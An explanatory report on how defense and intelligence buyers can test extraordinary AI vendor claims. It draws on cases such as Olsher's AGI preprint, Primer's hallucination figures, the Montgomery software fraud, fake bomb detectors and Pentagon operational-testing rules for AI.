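# Testing Extraordinary AI Claims in Defense and Intelligence Procurement

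## What vendors claim and how governments buy

Defense and intelligence procurement is how armed forces and spy agencies buy equipment, software and services, mostly from private companies. Artificial intelligence is a fast-growing part of it. US federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates spending for Congress. The Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, has a classified list of more than 200 AI activities.

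Most vendors offer these buyers an improvement on something already in use. An extraordinary claim is one that, if true, would put a product far beyond what the buyer has reason to expect. One example is the claim that a product has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that it matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, although AGI has no agreed definition or legal test. Another is provable safety, the claim that a mathematical proof, and not only testing, shows that a system cannot do certain harmful things. A third, which sounds more modest, is that the product almost never makes a mistake.

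### The first AGI, "provably safe"

In *Proof of Achievement of the First Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2024), Daniel Olsher of Integral Mind announced both the first AGI and the first superintelligence, a system that thinks better than people do. He called the system "provably safe" and "Extensively proven for the US Government", and listed the Defense Department and the intelligence community among his previous affiliations. The paper is a preprint, released without a journal's review. Olsher posted the first version on 18 January 2024.

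Olsher argues by deduction over 29 pages. He first defines intelligence as success at goals for which no rules exist, in environments that the agent has never seen and that keep changing. From this definition he derives a long list of requirements. An AGI must simulate the consequences of each option and reason from cause to effect. It must use no statistics and no training data, which rules out every large language model. He then describes his own design, which breaks knowledge into "atoms", very small pieces of meaning and causation that link into chains. He argues that atoms satisfy every requirement, so the system is an AGI.

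Olsher's safety claim rests on the same atoms. Human reviewers may answer only yes or no when asked whether an atom is obviously correct, and the builders keep splitting a disputed atom until nobody objects. Olsher reasons that once the atoms are right, the outputs must be right too, and the system can work out the moral effects of its actions and restrain itself. He says the guarantee holds "Barring an incorrect implementation or physical system failure". He also concedes that the knowledge base could in theory lack a cause that nobody thought of, though he reports that this has never been a problem in practice. Safety testers look largely for faulty code and unforeseen circumstances, so the guarantee leaves out much of what would worry a buyer.

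The preprint contains no experiment, score or comparison with another system. It mentions no contract, and its reference list includes no government document. Its "Olsher Test" for AGI is a list of properties and abilities that someone must show to hold in all cases, with no set tasks for an evaluator to run. Olsher gives no examples because, he argues, successes on individual tasks cannot prove generality. He relies instead on "proof by property", an argument that the design as a whole has the right features. He is right that no number of successes proves a claim about every possible problem, but one ordinary task that the system could not do would refute it. Olsher accepts this when he writes that in AGI "weakness anywhere is weakness everywhere". His principle also undermines his own appeal to government experience, since deployments for an agency are individual examples too.

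*Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), an independent survey of research on how computers draw conclusions from text, describes one of Olsher's earlier projects, COGBASE, a database of 2.7 million concepts and 10 million commonsense facts about them. This is evidence of a knowledge base, but far from evidence of AGI. Web searches turn up no US contract, test report or official statement about the system. A buyer would still need to check USAspending, the official database of federal awards, and SBIR.gov, the official database of small-business research funding, before concluding that the public record is empty.

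The lack of a public record does not prove that a vendor has no contract. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes a $3.5 million contract that hardly anyone had spotted, although OpenAI is one of the best-known companies in the world. The disclosure was visible only to people who logged in to the procurement database. Rather than rely on a web search, an official with the right clearances can ask the vendor for a contract number, a contracting officer's name and the test report, and then check all three with the agency concerned.

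### Near-zero error

Primer, an American company, sells software that searches and summarizes large collections of documents for military and intelligence analysts. *AI-powered search, discovery, and analysis tailored to your mission* (2024), a Primer press release of 14 October, advertised "near-zero hallucination rates" and 99.9% accuracy in retrieval-augmented generation. Hallucinations are false or unsupported statements that a language model produces. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software first finds relevant documents in the customer's files, and the model then writes its answer from them. Primer adds a stage that checks each claim in the answer against the source cited for it. According to the release, this stage catches over 99% of errors before they reach users.

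This claim is much easier to test than Olsher's because it comes with numbers, but the numbers do not all measure the same thing. In Air Force Times' report on the launch, *PrimerAI introduces near-zero hallucination update to AI platform* (2024), the chief executive, Sean Moriarty, gave a hallucination rate of 0.3%, against 10% for many other platforms. Primer's product sheet, *RAG-Verification*, reports that the error rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o model fell from 9% to 0.3%, which means that the tool removes about 97% of errors. If a tool starts at 10% and catches 99% of its errors, 0.1% get through, which agrees with the press release. At 0.3%, 1,000 answers would contain three errors rather than one. In July 2024 Primer (2024) had used another measure, saying that it corrected around 95% of inaccuracies on the first attempt and warned the user about any that remained. An error that the software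 flags but does not fix could count as either a success or a failure.

The product sheet names no test set, gives no number of trials, and doesn't make clear whether 0.3% is the error rate per factual claim or per answer. If it is per claim, and errors are independent, about 3% of answers containing ten claims will have at least one error, compared with 0.3% if it is per answer. The rate also depends on what counts as an error. A checker that compares an answer with its sources will pass a faithful summary of a false report, and it has no obvious way to detect that the answer left out a crucial report. Moriarty made part of this point in an interview with Air Force Times, saying that the present world is "not a zero-defect world" and that human judgment can taint the underlying data.

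Primer (2024) has since added an editor's note above the release on its website, explaining that the company now emphasizes transparency and traceability rather than specific percentages. The 99.9% figure is still in the text below. A buyer today would need to ask which figure, if any, the company will commit to in a contract.

That December, another vendor, Acurai (2024), went further and announced that it had completely eliminated hallucinations, but it tied the claim to RAGTruth, a public dataset. A skeptic can rerun the test on that dataset, but a buyer still lacks a held-out task that neither the vendor nor the model has seen before the test.

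### From requirement to fielding

GAO divides a federal purchase into pre-award, award and post-award phases, and a typical purchase goes through seven steps within them. An intelligence office that wants software to summarize foreign-language reports, for example, first writes a requirement, such as that no more than three statements in a thousand may lack support in the source. It then issues a solicitation, which invites offers and explains how the office will choose among them. Vendors reply with proposals, where extraordinary claims usually first appear. The office makes an award by signing a contract with one vendor. It then tests what the vendor delivers, decides on acceptance (whether to take delivery and pay), and fields the product by giving it to working analysts.

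In this sequence, testing follows the award, so a claim can win a contract before anyone has checked it. Guidance issued by the White House budget office in April 2025 encourages agencies to test AI both before and after award, on data the vendor cannot see. Some programs already do something similar. Officials at Maven, a Defense Department program that uses AI to pick out potential targets in imagery for people to assess, told GAO that they tried out several vendors' products under relatively small contracts before committing to larger purchases.

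GAO found that vendors sometimes introduced AI to agencies that had not stated a requirement for it. For example, the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, bought maintenance-tracking software that came with a chatbot. Without a stated requirement, a buyer has no written standard to test the chatbot against.

The type of agreement matters as much as the steps in the purchase. An ordinary contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules. The buyer can agree to a firm fixed price if it can state definite requirements, but otherwise it may have to reimburse the vendor's costs. An other transaction is an agreement, often for a prototype, that is exempt from most of those rules. It attracts companies that dislike government accounting and intellectual-property terms, but GAO warns that it risks reducing accountability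 and transparency. In July 2025 the Defense Department used other transactions with four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. One of the companies was xAI, according to *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025). A ceiling is the most the department may spend under the agreement, not a payment, and such an award does not prove that the vendor's product works.

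The third route is a subscription to a commercial model that the vendor runs. It is quick, but the vendor can replace the model after the buyer has tested it. Officials who run USAi, a platform that offers federal staff several companies' models, therefore repeat the same tests on the models over time. An existing contract can also omit testing altogether. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used one to meet a deadline, and its officials found that they could not require the vendor to test the product after award.

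### Kinds of test

A vendor's report that its product passed a test means little until the buyer knows which kind of test it was. A developmental test checks, while the product is still being built, whether it meets its technical specification, which states precisely what the product must or must not do. An operational test checks whether the product works for its real users, on the real mission, in realistic conditions. An acceptance test decides whether the buyer takes delivery and pays. Its content may come from either of the other two, depending on the contract.

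Engineers similarly distinguish verification, which is checking whether a product meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether a product that meets its specification is useful for the job. The summarizing software might make three unsupported statements in a thousand on clean news articles, the most its specification allows, but do badly on garbled transcripts of radio traffic, which the specification doesn't cover. FEMA had a similar problem with software that assesses storm and flood damage from aerial images. Officials found that the model struggled to distinguish types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images.

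Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI products do not yet exist, because the products vary so much.

### Secrecy, urgency and scarce expertise

Civilian agencies face all of these problems too, but defense and intelligence buyers face additional ones, most obviously secrecy. GAO's auditors could pick their civilian cases largely from public inventories of AI projects, but they had to find military ones through Pentagon officials and a classified list. When the data, the mission and the contract are all secret, outside researchers cannot repeat a test, and one office may never learn that another has already tried the product and dropped it.

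Urgency can also lead agencies to buy without well-defined requirements. The Defense Department first funded Maven this way because it wanted new capabilities as fast as possible. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now runs the program, told GAO that they therefore could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, and they have been adding performance requirements to follow-on contracts. Still, agencies have a reason to hurry. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, and that at this pace agencies are no longer buying innovation.

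All five agencies that GAO examined reported too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. One team at Veterans Affairs, a civilian department, struggled even to set the criteria for choosing among vendors. A classified program draws on the same small pool but can use only people with a clearance, so those best able to judge an extraordinary claim may not be allowed to evaluate it.

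### Two ways to be wrong

A buyer that accepts a false claim loses money and, worse, may act on the product's output, as American officials did in 2003 with Dennis Montgomery's supposed method of finding terrorist messages in television broadcasts. A buyer that rejects a true claim goes without a capability that a rival may acquire. This second error leaves less of a record, because agencies don't hold inquiries into software they never bought. Raising the pass mark on a given test rejects more bad products but also more good ones, so reducing both errors requires better evidence.

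The second error is a practical concern even if extraordinary claims are nearly always wrong. A buyer judges what is extraordinary by what AI could do when they last looked, and that judgment goes out of date quickly. Researchers at Stanford University, whose work GAO cites, found that the computing power used to train notable AI models doubles about every five months. At that rate, it grows roughly 28-fold in the two years that an ordinary contract can take to award. More computing power does not make any particular vendor's claim true, but a promise that looked absurd when the office wrote its requirement may look much less so by the time it signs the contract.

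The reliability of a passed test depends partly on how many such claims are true. Suppose 5 claims in 100 are true, and a test passes 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. Four or five sound products pass, along with nine or ten unsound ones, so roughly two passes in three are mistakes. If 50 of the 100 are true, the same test passes 45 sound products and 5 unsound ones. Nobody knows the real proportion for AI products sold to armies and spy agencies, and it may change between a solicitation and an award as the technology improves.

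## Past purchases that rested on false or inflated claims

### Dennis Montgomery and eTreppid

One of the best-documented false claims that agencies paid for came from Dennis Montgomery, a programmer with a two-year degree in medical technology, who founded eTreppid Technologies in 1998 with Warren Trepp, a Nevada investor. Montgomery first offered Hollywood a way to color old films and Las Vegas casinos a way to spot cheats, with little success. From 2002 he found customers in Washington. He said his software could detect hostile submarines, recognize faces and weapons in video from Predator drones, and find messages hidden for al-Qaeda in the broadcasts of Al Jazeera, the Qatari news channel.

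Lichtblau and Risen (2011), in the New York Times investigation *Dubious Deal, Cloaked by National Security Claim*, put the resulting contracts at more than $20 million. Aram Roston, who investigated Montgomery for Playboy, estimated $30 to $40 million in the Democracy Now! interview *The Man Who Conned the Pentagon*, but said that nobody knows for sure. Much of the other detail comes from James Risen's 2014 book *Pay Any Price* and from Montgomery's libel suit over it. The judges in that suit summarized the book at length, but their summaries are not findings that everything in it is true.

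By late 2003 CIA officials were visiting eTreppid's offices in Reno to watch the software, according to the book as summarized by the trial judge, Contreras (2016), in *Montgomery v. Risen*. Montgomery reported strings such as AA or UA followed by two or three digits, which the agency took for flight numbers, and others that looked like map coordinates. On 21 December the government raised its terrorism alert level to orange, or "high". Myers and Roston (2005) reported for NBC News, in *Bogus analysis led to terror alert in Dec. 2003*, that the government also had almost 30 international flights canceled. A former senior intelligence official told Lichtblau and Risen that officials had discussed shooting down airliners.

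Tom Ridge, then secretary of homeland security, confirmed to NBC that there had been no secret messages. He called the CIA's analysis a significant factor in the alert but not the only one, and he defended the alert as the right decision given the information available. Intelligence agencies had picked up other threatening talk, and there had been a terrorist attack in Saudi Arabia. Senior officials told NBC, however, that the broadcasts were the key piece of information behind the alert.

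The CIA's Directorate of Science and Technology vouched for the software, but Montgomery would not explain how it worked. Talking Points Memo's *Bush Admin Raised Terror Alert Based On Con Man’s Al Jazeera* quotes an officer from Roston's article who asked for the algorithms and did not get them. Few people could object, because the agency kept the analysis secret even from most of its own staff. Some senior officials in its clandestine service and Counterterrorism Center did learn of it and, according to NBC's sources, found the theory implausible. Frances Townsend, a former homeland security adviser, told Playboy that the White House had relied on technical people to say whether the idea was feasible.

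Steganography, the hiding of a message inside an image or another file, is a real technique, and television networks routinely hide digital watermarks in their video, so the idea was not absurd. But Montgomery's results were hard to disprove. A large airline uses so many flight numbers that two or three arbitrary digits will often match a real flight. Roston said that Montgomery sometimes supplied only a latitude, which is a line around the whole globe, and then suggested a place along it. When the government canceled a flight and no attack followed, a believer could credit the warning. Schneier (2005) pointed out in *Terrorists, Steganography, and False Alarms* that anyone who looks at enough noise will find a signal by chance, so only a signal that rises above chance is worth anything.

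French officials, angry about the grounded Air France flights, demanded to know the source of the threat. Their demand led to a study in which a technology company tried to find or recreate the codes and found none. Risen says the French arranged the study, while Roston says the CIA and the French commissioned it together. The engineers' reason, according to Daub (2014) in *How a Reno casino con man duped the CIA*, was that an Al Jazeera picture had too few pixels to hold the messages. John Brennan, who in 2003 ran the center that shared terrorism intelligence across the government, told the Senate in 2013 that the program had proved not to be a source of accurate information. In *Questions for the Record*, he also denied championing it and said his center had received the data from the CIA and included it in analytic reports where appropriate.

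Before the first flight was canceled, an analyst could have run a much cheaper test by giving Montgomery a stack of unlabeled recordings. The stack would have included two copies of some Al Jazeera broadcasts, some clips from other channels, and a few clips in which the CIA had hidden its own codes. Working software should return the same codes for both copies of a broadcast, find the planted codes, and report little or nothing in the other clips. The test would have been fair to Montgomery, since a real decoder would have passed and he could have kept his algorithm secret. It would have taken perhaps a few days.

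#### Later buyers

Lichtblau and Risen report that in 2003 CIA officials came to believe the technology was fake, but apparently did not tell the military's Special Operations Command, which had a contract with eTreppid. The command and the Air Force had awarded the company almost $10 million, mainly for the drone-video software. In 2006 Montgomery and Trepp sued each other, and eTreppid employees told federal investigators that Montgomery had rigged demonstrations. He found a new backer, Edra Blixseth, and kept selling through her company, Blxware.

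The Air Force knew of some of the doubts when it bought Blxware's software. It began negotiating a $3 million contract in late 2008, without competing bids. The contracting officer, Joseph Liberatore, acknowledged in emails that other agencies were skeptical, described himself as one of the "believers", and wrote that if those agencies examined the deal "we are all toast". An official later told Playboy that the Air Force was just looking at the software to see if there was anything there. That aim could justify a small trial, but not a $3 million contract for a product that an earlier study had discredited. In January 2009 the Air Force appears to have used the technology to look for Somalis supposedly plotting to disrupt President Obama's inauguration. Within days, intelligence officials said the plot had never existed. The Air Force canceled the contract that May because the company had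 not met expectations. By then, according to Roston, it appeared to have paid $2.5 million.

Agencies showed little public sign of having learned from this. Former officials told Lichtblau and Risen that the CIA never assessed how the mistake had happened and that nobody was held accountable. Playboy, however, reported that the agency had passed the case to its counterintelligence staff to find out where it had gone wrong. The Justice Department obtained court orders keeping details of the technology secret. The government has not tried to recover the money, and as of 2011 it had not charged Montgomery with wrongdoing in the contracts.

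#### Allegations and denials

The contracts, the canceled flights and the absence of any secret messages are well established. The claim that Montgomery faked his demonstrations comes from former associates, some of whom were in legal disputes with him. Trepp told the FBI that Montgomery once stood in a field with a toy bazooka that the software was supposed to recognize from far away. He said Montgomery used a hidden cell phone to signal an employee in an otherwise empty office, who pressed a key to put a picture of a bazooka on the screen that visiting officers were watching. Other employees described similar tricks to the FBI and to Roston. No court has ruled on these accounts, and the FBI's investigation, which concerned data allegedly stolen from eTreppid, collapsed after a judge found its search of Montgomery's home improper.

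Montgomery denies it all. He says that the employees lied, that the Air Force issued a report verifying the tests, and that the CIA came to him with the idea of studying Al Jazeera. In the libel case he testified that the software had worked, still worked and had predicted real terrorist incidents. But when lawyers in an earlier case asked him in November 2010 whether it was a "complete fraud", he invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself.

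He has twice had the chance to resolve the question by producing the software. In his dispute with Trepp, a Nevada court ordered him to hand it over and fined him $2,500 for each day he refused, and he settled without producing it. In the libel suit, he said he had given his only copy to the FBI, two days before a hearing on whether he must produce it. The FBI offered to help find it if he would say where to look among 51.6 million files. He then swore that he did not believe he had given it to the bureau, or had even had access to it. He also suggested that the software was classified, which the trial judge doubted, according to Courthouse News.

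Montgomery had to show that Risen's account was false, and in *Montgomery v. Risen* the appeal judge, Pillard (2017), held that he had offered virtually no evidence that it was. The courts did not rule that the software was fake. Pillard noted that even if the software were classified, Montgomery could have asked the court to review it privately or supplied a detailed sworn description. When a vendor says that secrecy prevents a test, a buyer can likewise offer a cleared evaluator and a secure room.

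The drone software was even easier to check than the codes. An officer could have carried the object, chosen when to show it, and kept eTreppid's staff away from every keyboard. These are ordinary precautions against staged demonstrations.

### Bomb detectors and blind tests

Montgomery refused to let anyone examine his software, but agencies have also bought dubious bomb detectors from several companies even though anyone could examine the devices. The typical product is a handle with a free-swinging antenna that is supposed to turn toward explosives, drugs or people. Sniffex Questions' *Is Sniffex Really First of Its Kind* (2007), a post on a blog critical of one such device, lists several look-alikes, including the Quadro Tracker, the MOLE, Sniffex, the GT200 and the ADE 651.

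The antenna moves because of the ideomotor effect, in which small unconscious hand movements tilt a loosely balanced object toward the place where its holder expects to find something. An operator who already knows or suspects where the explosives are can therefore get a convincing result without cheating, which makes even sincere customers' reports unreliable evidence that the device works. The remedy is a double-blind test, in which neither the operator nor anyone in contact with the operator knows where the explosives are.

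The Quadro Tracker was on sale in the United States by 1995. According to The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Quadro QRS 250G "Detector"*, it cost about $1,000, though some schools and government agencies paid as much as $8,000. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, took one apart and found nothing inside the plastic box. A federal court banned its sale in 1996. Opening the case was enough to discredit this device, but a vendor can put a circuit board inside the next model, so a performance test is harder to evade.

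In March 1998, Sandia National Laboratories ran a double-blind test of the DKL LifeGuard, a device for finding people through walls, at the request of the Energy Department's security office. Sandia reported that the device did no better than chance. The testers lined up five large plastic crates, one of which held a person, about 15 meters from the device. That was within its published range of 20 meters, and Murray's *Double-blind evaluation of the DKL LifeGuard Model 2* records that a senior manager from the manufacturer operated it, so the company could not blame the result on an unfair distance or an untrained user.

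The National Institute of Justice's *Product Alert MOLE Programmable Detection System* reports that in 2002 Sandia tested the MOLE, made by Global Technical of Kent, England. The target was about 20 grams of C4 explosive inside a plastic film canister. The Institute's *Double-Blind Field Evaluation of the MOLE Programmable Detection System* reports that the MOLE found it in 6 of 20 trials, and guessing would have found it in about 5. Guessing would score 6 or better about 38% of the time, while a detector that was right in 90% of trials would score 6 or worse less than once in a billion tests. Twenty trials were plenty because the claimed performance was so far from chance. The testers also checked the outsides of the test materials for traces of explosives, so that nobody could blame the result on contamination.

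Sniffex was a Bulgarian invention marketed from Irving, Texas. Its sellers claimed it could detect a tenth of a pound of explosives and work from 300 feet away. The US Navy tested it at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona soon after the London bombings of July 2005. Extracts from the Navy's report appear in Sniffex Questions' *Does Sniffex Work* (2007). The testers set a far easier task than the sales literature described, using at least 20 pounds of explosives at 10 to 25 feet and letting the vendor make as many passes as he wanted before deciding. He was right 23% of the time, no better than chance (Grabell and Case, *Bomb detector flunked tests; Navy still bought it*, 2007).

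An incident in the Navy's test shows the ideomotor effect. The operator walked around a building that he had been told contained explosives, and the antenna swung toward it. While he was noting this success, two trucks carrying 1,000 pounds of explosives drove up to about 20 feet behind him, but the antenna did not react.

The chief executive, Paul Johnson, admitted that the test had been "an utter failure", but said that explosive residue at the proving ground had interfered with the device. According to the Navy, the vendor never suggested during the tests that the devices were malfunctioning. Buyers can guard against this kind of excuse by having the vendor first try the product on the site, with the explosives in plain view, and sign a statement that conditions are suitable. Johnson also produced a letter from a Bulgarian official reporting over 90% accuracy. That figure means little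 unless the operators did not know where the explosives were and someone also counted false alarms.

In January 2007, eighteen months after the Navy's test, a Special Operations command in Hawaii that relied on the Navy for its contracting bought eight Sniffex devices for $48,095.65. The command would not say whether it had known of the Navy's report. A spokeswoman told the Dallas Morning News that the command had been "ripped off", then withdrew the remark and said the military was reviewing the purchase. Calling the Navy's testers before buying would have been the easiest way to check the devices.

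The ADE 651 did far more damage. Its British seller, James McCormick, had started with a novelty golf-ball finder that cost about $20. He charged up to about $40,000 for his detectors and sold thousands, mostly to Iraq, whose police used them to search for car bombs at checkpoints. British police put his total sales at about £50 million. In January 2010 the BBC had computer scientists at Cambridge examine a card that supposedly tuned the device to explosives, and they found only a shop anti-theft tag. Britain then banned exports of the device to Iraq and Afghanistan.

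A London jury convicted McCormick of fraud in April 2013, and the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. That summer another jury convicted Gary Bolton of Global Technical over the GT200, and he received seven years. Sandia had tested the company's MOLE eleven years earlier. The GT200 nonetheless reached Thailand, where devices of this type caused deaths, according to Port Technology's *Recognizing Bogus Explosive and Drug Detection Technology*. Iraq's prime minister ordered the police to stop using their detectors only in July 2016, after a truck bomb in Baghdad killed hundreds of people. An afternoon of trials with explosive hidden in one of four boxes could have exposed the devices before Iraq bought any.

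### Virtual Case File and Trailblazer

Most vendors who fail to deliver are not frauds. General Victor Renuart, a former head of US Northern Command, told Lichtblau and Risen that he had seen many people who truly believed in breakthroughs that turned out not to be real. Large software projects are especially prone to this because the buyer and the vendor can share mistaken optimism.

In June 2001 the FBI hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to modernize its investigative software. After the September 11 attacks the bureau expanded the plan into the Virtual Case File, which was to replace a largely paper-based system for managing investigations. SAIC delivered a version in December 2003, but the FBI rejected it, listing 17 deficiencies. An arbitrator later broke these down into 59 issues and attributed 40 to SAIC's errors and 19 to the FBI's changes to its requirements.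 The bureau abandoned the system in 2005. It had cost about $170 million, including about $105 million for code that the bureau could not use.

A February 2005 audit by the Justice Department's inspector general put much of the blame on the FBI, which had defined its requirements poorly and kept revising them. The bureau had five permanent or acting chief information officers in about three years. The contract reimbursed SAIC's costs but contained no firm milestones, no points at which the FBI had to decide whether to continue, and no penalties for delay. An acceptance test caught the bad software, but only after the FBI had paid for most of the work.

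A cheaper test would have been to give each finished part to a few agents in one field office and ask them to open, search and update a real case. The FBI ran a pilot in its New Orleans office, but not until early 2005. Such trials two years earlier would have exposed faulty code and, just as usefully, disagreements within the bureau about what the system was for.

Trailblazer was a National Security Agency program to find useful intelligence in the growing volume of email, phone and internet traffic. SAIC won a $280 million contract in 2002 to build a demonstration version. That year several former NSA officials complained to the Defense Department's inspector general that the agency had passed over ThinThread, a much cheaper system that some of them had helped to build. The inspector general concluded in a December 2004 audit, public only in heavily censored form, that the NSA was using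 its resources inefficiently on a system that would not fully exploit the traffic available to it. The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, told senators in 2005 that Trailblazer was hundreds of millions of dollars over budget and years late. The agency dropped it in 2006, and press estimates of the total cost exceed $1 billion.

The critics had an interest in their own system, and Hayden has argued that ThinThread could not handle the volume of traffic that the NSA collects. The agency could have tested both positions by running ThinThread and an early Trailblazer prototype on the same recorded traffic, in growing amounts, and counting how many known items of interest each one found and how fast. If Hayden was right, ThinThread would have slowed down or failed as the volume rose. The trial would have cost very little compared with the program, but the agency would still have had to work out what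 it needed the system to do.

### Which failures a test would have caught

The table sets the main cases side by side. The last column gives a check that was within the buyer's means at the time.

| Case | Claim or promise | Money | How long it lasted | What exposed it | Cheapest earlier check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery | Finds al-Qaeda codes in television broadcasts | Over $20 million, including his other software | 2003 to 2009, despite CIA doubts from 2003 | Engineers' study prompted by France | Unlabeled recordings with duplicates and planted codes |
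| Sniffex | Detects explosives up to 300 feet away | $48,095.65 for eight devices | Bought 18 months after a failed Navy test | Navy test, then newspaper inquiries | A call to the Navy's testers |
| ADE 651 | Detects explosives at checkpoints | About £50 million in sales | In use in Iraq until 2016 | BBC report and British police | Twenty trials with a hidden sample |
| Virtual Case File | Replaces the FBI's paper-based case system | About $170 million | 2001 to 2005 | FBI's checks on delivery | Early trials by agents in one office |
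| Trailblazer | Finds intelligence in mass digital traffic | Reportedly over $1 billion | Canceled in 2006 | Insiders' complaint and an audit | Side-by-side trial with ThinThread |

A small performance test would have stopped the Montgomery and detector purchases, because the sellers claimed specific abilities that the products apparently lacked entirely. The two software projects went wrong mainly because of problems with requirements and management. Testing could have revealed the trouble sooner, but the FBI would still have needed to settle its requirements and write a contract that let it stop paying.

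In two of these cases, the technology had already been tested. The CIA had the engineers' findings on Montgomery, and the Navy had its own results on Sniffex, but other parts of the military still made purchases. A shared record of failed tests would have helped those later buyers more than another test. Classification makes such a record hard to keep, but even an entry with only the vendor's name and a contact at the testing agency would prompt buyers to ask about earlier results.

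These cases are a biased sample of extraordinary claims. Montgomery's story came out because flights were canceled, a foreign government complained and two business partners sued each other. A classified product that does nothing may never attract such attention. Few doubtful programs get an outside review like the one the CIA commissioned of its research into psychic "remote viewing". The sample also omits true claims, whether agencies accepted or rejected them, so it cannot show what share of extraordinary claims is false.

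The sample also overrepresents products with no ability at all, because they are the easiest to expose. Most AI products on offer today work to some degree. Twenty trials can distinguish a working bomb detector from a coin toss, but they cannot distinguish an error rate of 0.3%, like the one Primer advertised, from one of 3%. A product with a 3% error rate would give 20 independent answers without a mistake more than half the time.

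## How operational testing works and who can waive it

To judge a product that partly works, a buyer has to watch its real users do real work with it. Congress requires such testing for major weapons, and in 1983 it created the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, or test director, to oversee it. The president nominates the director, subject to Senate confirmation. The director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, so officials who want a weapon cannot soften the findings before the Secretary and Congress see them.

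Two sections of Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces, set the rules. Section 139 establishes the director's post and defines operational testing as field testing under realistic combat conditions to find out whether weapons, equipment or munitions are effective and suitable when typical troops use them. A weapon is effective if troops can carry out the mission with it, and suitable if they can learn to use it and keep it running.

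Under section 4171, a major weapon cannot go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batch, until its operational test is complete. The director must approve the test plan in writing beforehand and report afterwards on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon proved effective and suitable. The contractor's employees may not take part in the test, except in jobs they would also do in combat. That rule would have kept eTreppid's employees out of any trial of Montgomery's software. An assessment based only on simulation or program documents does not count as an operational test, so an argument from design alone, like Olsher's, could not satisfy the law.

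The law requires operational testing to be finished before a weapon enters full production, but the Secretary may approve production even after a damning report. The Secretary may also send early copies to the troops before the test is over. In practice, much of the pressure to build a weapon that performs well comes from the threat of an embarrassing report to Congress.

### One system from plan to report

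*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) describes a hypothetical program that helps illustrate the process. The system combines optical imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets, and a human operator decides whether to act. It runs on equipment near the front, where connections are poor. Suppose the test director has put it on the oversight list, which names the programs whose operational testing the director supervises.

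The program office first writes a test strategy. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024) governs operational testing, and its companion manual, *DoDM 5000.100* (2024), gives procedures for what operational testers contribute to the strategy. The testers must decide which missions the system must support, what they will measure, and which people, data and test ranges they need. They do this early to keep the program from choosing a pass mark that fits its results.

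Developmental tests come next. Engineers might run the model on recorded imagery and check its recognition rate against the specification, often with the vendor present. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for this stage, also calls for them to assess calibrated trust, meaning that operators rely on the system about as much as its record warrants. If operators trust it too much, the program can still redesign the display or change the plan for using the system, either of which would cost far more after the operational test.

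A test agency independent of the office developing the system then runs the operational test. Each service has one, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. For the targeting system, the agency would bring in soldiers with the same rank and training as its eventual users, give them the ordinary instructions, and put them through a series of missions. Some missions would involve fog, decoys, jamming or a dead radio link. A second team could attempt the same missions with existing equipment, because without a comparison the testers cannot tell how much the AI contributed.

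The testers need measures for the model and for the mission. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which adapts operational testing to AI, defines three for the model. Accuracy is the share of its judgments that are correct, precision is the share of its alarms that correspond to real targets, and recall is the share of real targets that it finds.

Suppose the system sees 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. It flags 24 vehicles, and 18 of them are launchers. It has made eight mistakes (six false alarms and two missed launchers), so its accuracy is 99.2%, but its precision is 75% and its recall is 90%. A system that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise "99% accuracy" for a product when one in four of its alerts is false, which is a reason to ask for precision and recall whenever targets are rare.

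A commander still can't predict from those figures what will happen in use. Spotting all six false alarms takes the operator a few minutes, but if the operator approves them all, the unit fires at six wrong vehicles. Testers therefore also measure how fast the system responds, how often it does something nobody asked for, and whether operators notice when it goes wrong.

When testing ends, the agency writes up the results, and the test director sends an independent evaluation to the Secretary and to Congress. A good report describes the conditions in which the system performs poorly. A commander who knows that recall falls from 90% in clear weather to 60% in snow can switch the system off when it snows. Reporting only the 80% average over the whole test would hide the problem.

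### What the AI manual adds

The most valuable part of the Department of Defense manual is its rules on data. Developers train the model on one dataset, tune it on a second and check the finished version on a third, which they share with the testers. The testers keep a fourth dataset to themselves, which is the Pentagon's version of a held-out task. This dataset must share no items with the other three, resemble real operations, include conditions missing from the training data and account for erroneous inputs. The program manager and the test organizations appoint a trusted agent to help maintain the test data, which should become more comprehensive over time.

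Withholding test images is not enough if they look almost the same as the training images. The manual suggests measuring how similar the two sets are, and how closely the test data match the conditions where troops will use the system. FEMA could have used the second measure on its damage-assessment model.

The manual also tells testers to work with the program manager to get contract terms that give them access to the training data, the trained model and the developer's methods. Testers must examine how well the system withstands deliberate attacks, such as an enemy corrupting its training data. The program manager must set criteria for retesting the system after fielding, because a new sensor or a retrained model can invalidate earlier results.

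The manual does not apply to generative AI, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and reward), or "other advanced types of AI". Its guidance would otherwise suit many extraordinary claims about AI. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and the department promised to update it once procedures for the other types mature. Yet under the manual, planners should allow for hallucinations, which are mainly a problem of generative models. A genuine AGI would presumably be outside the manual's scope too.

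Section 4171 and the parent instruction apply to a weapon that contains a language model. Testers must still test it, but they have no AI procedures written for that kind of model. They are free to apply the rule on withheld data, which works as well for a chatbot as for an image classifier.

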